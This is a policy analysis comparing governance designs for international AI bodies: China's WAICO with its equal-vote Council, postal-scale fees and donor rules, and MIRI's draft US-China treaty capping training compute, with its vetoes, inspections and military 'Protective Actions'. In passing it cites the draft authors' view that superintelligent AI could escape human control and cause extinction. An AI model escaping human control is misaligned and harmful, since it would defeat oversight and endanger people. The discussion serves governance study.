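The figures for 29 and 38 members describe a future Council, because only states that have ratified the agreement will count. Under Article 15, WAICO can begin with three such states. Magliveras warns that two of them would then make a quorum and that one yes vote could decide a matter. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because if both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both to agree.

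China could decide alone in such a Council only if everyone else present abstained, but otherwise it would need the support of just one other state. The other two members could also, in theory, meet and outvote it, but two small states seem unlikely to do this to the country that founded and hosts the organisation.

The first members must adopt rules of procedure, financial regulations and a scale of fees, and will presumably choose the first head of the Secretariat. Countries that ratify later will join after these decisions have been made. If all 38 countries eventually join and vote, changing an early rule will take 26 votes, so any 13 members can block a change. China and one partner might therefore write a rule early on that China could later preserve with the support of 12 other members.

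A good reason to start with so few members is that no country can hold up the agreement by refusing to ratify, as the United States and Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol. The founders of the IAEA also wanted to prevent this but still required 18 ratifications. An AI treaty could keep the low threshold and make every rule adopted by the first members expire when the twentieth state joins, unless the larger Council adopts it again.

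### Fees on the postal scale

Under Article 9, the Council will set annual fees according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the UPU model.

A flatter fee scale would probably make WAICO look less dependent on China. The UN assesses China for about 20% of its regular budget and the other 36 countries on SESEC's list for only about 6% combined. If WAICO set fees in the same proportions, China would pay roughly three-quarters of its assessed budget. The UPU has traditionally used a much flatter scale, from 50 units for the richest countries down to one, with half a unit for the least developed. If China paid 50 units, four other large members paid 10 each, and the remaining 33 paid one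 each, China would owe 50 of 123 units, or 41%.

That is still nearly twice the 22% the United States was paying when it forced out the head of the OPCW. Poor countries also pay more under a flatter scale and may fall behind on payments. And WAICO does not fully control the scale. The Universal Postal Union's *Third Additional Protocol to the General Regulations* amended the article on contribution classes, and WAICO's Council will have to decide whether its own fees should follow such changes.

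The agreement also lets members leave with at least a year's notice, though they still owe any unpaid contributions. It is clearer about withdrawal than the WHO's constitution, but it gives WAICO no way to collect the money. If China left, the other members would also need a new headquarters.

### Gifts from companies

WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. Under Article 9, the Council must approve the contribution, and the contribution may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organisation's purposes, objectives or functions.

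The Council seems to be the only body that could enforce the second condition, because the agreement creates no court, ethics committee or other organ to hear a complaint. Members that want the money would decide whether it was safe to take, including any government that expected to benefit from the gift. Under the voting rules above, as few as 18 of 38 members could accept it over the objections of others.

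The condition might also miss the most common kind of influence. Suppose a cloud-computing company offers to train officials from 20 member countries and uses its own models in the courses. The officials later look for similar systems through WAICO's matching service, and the company makes several sales. The company has only chosen which of WAICO's purposes to pay for, as the WHO's donors do when they earmark their grants. It has not distorted those purposes, since members asked WAICO both to train people and to match buyers with suppliers.

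WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. Magliveras takes this to mean that it could sell services to members and others. If it took a fee for each project it arranged, its staff would have a reason to favour large projects, and the suppliers able to carry them out, even when the country needed something else.

The Council could still make the condition work through its financial regulations. It could publish every offer before voting on it, limit how much one company and its affiliates may give, and refuse money from any company that hopes to sell through the matching service. It could also let a few members, perhaps five, send a disputed gift to outside auditors, so that the majority that wanted the money would no longer be the only judge. The auditors' objection would stand unless two-thirds of all members overruled it.

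Companies have fewer formal routes into the Council itself. According to SESEC, the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but SESEC does not mention companies. A member could still put a company executive on its own delegation, as Nauru did at the Seabed Authority.

### What a founder and host can do without a veto

When Xi announced the organisation on 17 July, he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", BRICS Africa Channel reported. Critics see a risk of one country dominating WAICO itself. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". One contributor to a discussion by CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, argues that China built it to make an alternative to rights-based AI governance seem normal, and considers China's bid for leadership more aspirational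 than effective so far.

China's strongest advantage is probably technology. It has frontier developers, while most of the other members have limited technological capabilities, as SESEC points out. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Members could adopt those standards without a vote. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and stores its data in formats those systems use will find it expensive to switch. If enough members do the same, a later Council decision to recommend those formats as a common standard would only confirm what they already use.

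Another contributor to the CEIAS discussion thinks it may be wrong to start by treating WAICO as a body that sets norms. That seems right for its first years, when the matching service and training may matter more than any text the Council adopts. Both services also give the Secretariat valuable information. If a health ministry asks for help finding a system to read X-rays, a company that hears about the request a month before its rivals has a large advantage. The Secretariat could prevent this by publishing requests to suppliers in all countries at the same time.

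Being the host gives China other advantages. China could refuse visas to delegates, as the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat. Local staff will also be the easiest to recruit, as they are for most international offices. Members could ask for a headquarters agreement that guarantees visas and protects the organisation's files and communications. They could also limit how many senior posts any one nationality may hold, and choose the head of the Secretariat from outside China.

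The United States has similar advantages as a founder and host of the IMF, so China is not unusual. But the IMF openly gives the United States more votes. WAICO promises equality in its rules, so outsiders will find it harder to see how much influence China has.

### Why other states joined

Countries have their own reasons for joining, and they give up little by doing so. WAICO's first priority is to train people and give developing countries access to AI technology. According to Xinhua, membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. A government with little money for AI can join, see what WAICO offers and continue to buy American systems.

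The list of members also suggests that signing does not mean loyalty to China. Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam dispute parts of the South China Sea with it. Kenya joined WAICO and two months later signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration on frontier AI, which China did not sign. If China tried to push a self-serving rule through the Council, it could not assume that 25 others would vote for it.

*China's WAICO Initiative*, published by the Turkish research centre ANKASAM, predicts that WAICO will become more multilateral as it grows. The voting arithmetic partly supports this. In a Council of 100 members that all voted, China would need 66 allies to pass a proposal and 33 to block one. But new members would reduce only China's voting weight. If most of them joined to obtain Chinese technology, more governments would depend on China.

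Members could reduce this dependence by using WAICO to bargain together. Thirty small buyers asking for the same terms, such as the right to move their data to another supplier, would be more likely to get them than one buyer alone. The organisation might then serve its members well even if China founded it mainly for its own reasons.

### What there is to control

The agreement gives WAICO no power to inspect data centres, license models or punish a state. A proposal on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog described a much stronger WAICO, a treaty body that could harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and stop AI capabilities from becoming too concentrated. It recommended an organisation of governments in which experts and civil society also took part. The signatories did create an organisation of governments, but they did not give it the job of monitoring compliance.

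Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce legally binding principles without another treaty, and that it might then shape the UN's work. The functions he lists give little support to the first idea, since "aligning" rules and "building consensus" are weaker than making law. Influence on the UN is more plausible. If the 38 members agreed on a common position in Shanghai, they would enter the next UN Dialogue with about a fifth of the General Assembly's votes.

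For now, capture would matter less at WAICO than at an inspectorate. A biased training programme can waste money and tie a country to one supplier, but it cannot shut down a laboratory. WAICO also has no authority over the United States. Any state may apply to join under Article 10, subject to the Council's approval, but American membership seems very unlikely while the US government rejects global governance of AI.

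WAICO's lack of power may also explain why China accepted equal votes. A Council that cannot order anyone to do anything poses little risk to China, even when China loses a vote. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where members decide how to use billions of dollars, China kept enough votes for a veto. So its acceptance of one vote at WAICO is weak evidence that it would accept the same terms in a body that could inspect Chinese developers. If members later added inspectors to WAICO, the inspectors would be based in Shanghai, in one of the two countries they most needed to inspect.

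## A draft AI treaty led by the United States and China

WAICO will seat every member in one council with equal votes. By contrast, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has no plenary and gives the most important decisions to a council with two members, the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

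MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says the institute had already sketched a treaty because members of Congress kept asking what would help. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist.

### What the draft would forbid

The main limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
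|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10^23 calculations.

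Countries would have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared, monitored sites. Only clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could stay elsewhere. A cluster of that size would need about a week of training to reach the draft's lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The halt could last for decades.

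### Why it starts with two states

The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, so a halt without either one would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every state to join, and they expect the United States and China to attract or pressure the others. For example, only members could normally buy AI chips.

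They also want the rules to change quickly, which is easier when fewer governments have to agree. If each government with a veto had an 80% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others, two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, five would all accept it 33% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since real governments influence one another. They are a good reason not to give twenty governments a veto, but a much weaker reason to deny other states a vote, because a large council can decide by majority.

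### The Council and the technical body

The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body. This body is the secretariat, but it has unusual powers to track chips, monitor training and adjust technical limits. The Council needs consensus for its own initiatives, so the United States and China must both agree. Either government can veto a decision by the technical body.

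Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight, because none of the Board's 35 members has a veto.

The Director-General serves four years and can be reappointed once. The Council can recall the Director-General. This would presumably count as one of the Council's own initiatives, so neither power could do it alone. The United States could not force out a Director-General, as it did José Bustani at the OPCW, unless China agreed. But the two together could dismiss a Director-General at any time, without giving a reason or holding a hearing. Either could also refuse a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have to please both. If they could not agree on anyone, the post might stay empty, as the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body have.

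Council members pay the whole regular budget and decide each member's share themselves. This keeps out company money and gives smaller donors no way to buy influence. But either the United States or China could cut off the technical body's funding by refusing to agree to a budget. A clause that carried over the previous year's budget would prevent this.

### How a limit could fall and rise again

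Suppose a new training method cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds. A run of about 3.3 × 10^23 calculations could then produce a model that used to need 10^24. To keep the same margin of safety, the technical body would have to lower the upper limit by two-thirds as well.

Its staff might notice the problem while testing newly trained models. Ordinarily, the Director-General proposes a lower limit, and either government can veto it. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the limit returns to 10^24 unless both governments approve the lower one.

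The draft does not make clear whether a government could use its general veto during the thirty days. If one could, an emergency limit might last only a few hours. The draft also leaves unclear whether the Director-General could reissue the same limit on day 31.

If China vetoed a cut to the training limit, American inspectors could still refuse to approve any run there above 10^22, even one below the existing limit. Chinese inspectors could do the same in the United States. Stopping a run that has already started would be harder. The technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but if the country where the model is being trained sits on the Council, its government could veto the order. The draft has no clause that lets inspectors withdraw their approval.

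Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. This is true of the written limits, but a fixed limit can become weaker without any amendment. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the upper limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years to stay equally strict. A government that wanted looser rules could veto each reduction. The ban on research is supposed to slow this progress, so how fast the limits weaken depends on how well the ban works.

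### When a Council member breaks the rules

The two vetoes prevent either power from running the organisation alone, but they also let each government block Council decisions against it. Companies have no seats or votes and could influence the Council only through a government.

Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The draft takes this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it. The draft would instead require approval from both members of its own council, the United States and China. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by withholding its consent. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Either power could protect a friendly country in the same way.

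Barring the accused state from voting, as the OPCW does, would not solve this, because its rival would then decide alone on a two-member council. The treaty would need a larger council or an independent panel to make the decision.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their own satellites and spies rather than rely on the Council for proof. The technical body would also have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous and could include inspectors and cameras. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures could work well between two governments with large intelligence services, each determined to catch the other cheating.

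If the United States or China cheated, the other could act without the Council's approval. Article XII lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions must be proportionate and a last resort, normally taken after sanctions and other pressure. Abecassis, who wrote the draft with three others, has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition like those former enemies have formed against a shared threat.

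This gives the treaty a means of enforcement that no veto can block, but using it would be very dangerous because both Council members have nuclear weapons. It is also nearly useless to weaker countries. Kenya, for example, would have the same legal right as the United States to attack an illegal data centre in China, but no realistic way to do so.

The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country on poor evidence, it could veto a Council finding that the attack was unjustified. Members must not retaliate against actions that meet the treaty's requirements, so the attacked country would want an impartial judge to decide whether the attack met them.

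Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's monitored chips, or keep important computers in third countries. Either would be a less violent response to open cheating, but neither would affect chips that a government had hidden.

### What other states would get

Other members could keep using existing AI and would normally get permission to buy chips. They could request inspections, suggest amendments and send a representative to the division that classifies research. The Council would have to invite them to a review conference every three years. It could let selected states join its discussions, or admit them as full members.

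Until it did, none of them would have a vote on the Council. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, without ratification by anyone else. The two powers would also control trade between other members. For example, a Dutch company could not sell a chipmaking machine to a South Korean one unless both the United States and China consented.

A state that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This rule also applies to the United States and China, but it would be much harder to enforce against them.

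The most important decision would be when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as years of success in solving problems with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they leave the details open. The amendment rule would also allow the two governments to exempt a joint project of their own and keep the ban for everyone else, although Scher and colleagues clearly do not want this and suggest that any later development should be monitored globally.

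The United States and China would jointly capture the organisation if they used their dominance to build the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent, while still forbidding everyone else to build it. Their dominance alone would not be capture, because the other members would have accepted it when they joined.

### Two plans with wider membership

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty that would rely on national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models in countries such as Britain and Japan. They found that the lowest training limits in earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Under their plan, the institutes would set and revise the limit.

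A developer could train a model above the limit if the institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable. The institutes would test the model at intervals during training, and if they judged it too dangerous, governments would have to make the developer pause. Approved private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and it would work only if the United States and China both joined.

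This plan gives a role to more countries and uses institutions that already exist, but it does not set out how the institutes would vote or what would happen if they disagreed. For security reasons, an institute might get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. A government that wanted its companies to lead could pressure its own institute. It could also ignore a warning, because governments are responsible for ordering the pause. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had found five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

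An older proposal, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), would also give companies and civil society votes in a UN-based body. In its plenary, states with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle group with 50 and the rest with 25, while companies and civil society would share 200. Companies would also sit on the Executive Council, where no member would have a veto, and private money would help fund the organisation.

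Suppose there were two states in the top group, 30 in the middle and 160 at the bottom. Before any extra votes, the United States and China would have less than 2% of the votes each, and companies and civil society would have about 3% together. Christoph would give the leading states extra votes for their technological contributions, but doesn't say how many. The companies' seats on the Council would therefore probably matter more than their votes in the plenary.

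The plan's main protection against capture, a 40% cap on the votes any member or coalition could use, also has a logical problem. Important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so none could pass if a "coalition" meant any group of members voting the same way. The cap could work only if it applied to formally declared blocs, and members could avoid it by not declaring one.

In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputies could order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and the full Council would review the order within 48 hours. Christoph also describes a two-thirds vote of the available Council members, so it is unclear which procedure would apply.

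| Plan | Who could stop an unsafe project | Who could protect it |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese draft | Either power's inspectors before training starts; the technical body afterwards | Either power, by vetoing a pause order |
| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes judge the risk, and the home government orders a pause | The home government, by refusing to act |
| UN-based organisation | The Council's chair and two deputies, subject to review | Enough Council members to defeat the order, possibly including companies |

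### Whether the few should act first

People who want the most capable states to act first can point to some recent progress. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that China's own record adds little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI might come to threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

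Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump in September to negotiate as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advises against relying on the two leaders to slow AI but also against ruling it out, which is a fair summary of the prospects.

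Talks between two governments can also begin with small steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the two would start with a joint declaration and research into verification, then exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come later. Christoph's organisation, by contrast, would have needed five to seven years to become fully operational. Forethought compares its own plan for a joint AI project with a UN-led one, and also considers a small coalition more feasible, though less legitimate.

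The best argument for giving every state a vote is that if superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, as the draft assumes, people in Nigeria and Brazil have as much at stake as people in California. The Cold War is an imperfect precedent for a treaty led by two countries. The American-Soviet missile treaties limited the weapons of the countries that signed them, whereas this draft would let two governments make rules for everyone else's laboratories. Enforcement would also depend on every member finding its own hidden chips and policing its own researchers, and governments with no say in the rules might not try very hard.

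Supporters of a two-power deal can answer that other countries already have no vote on what American and Chinese companies build. A halt imposed by two governments might protect them better than a race would. This is a strong argument for letting the two powers begin, but not for letting them keep control for decades. Intelsat's largest member gave up its majority, but the permanent members of the Security Council still have their vetoes after eighty years.

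A treaty could let the United States and China tighten limits quickly, without a vote of the other members. Raising a limit, exempting themselves or ending the halt would require both countries' agreement and the votes of two-thirds of all members, so each country would keep a veto over these decisions.
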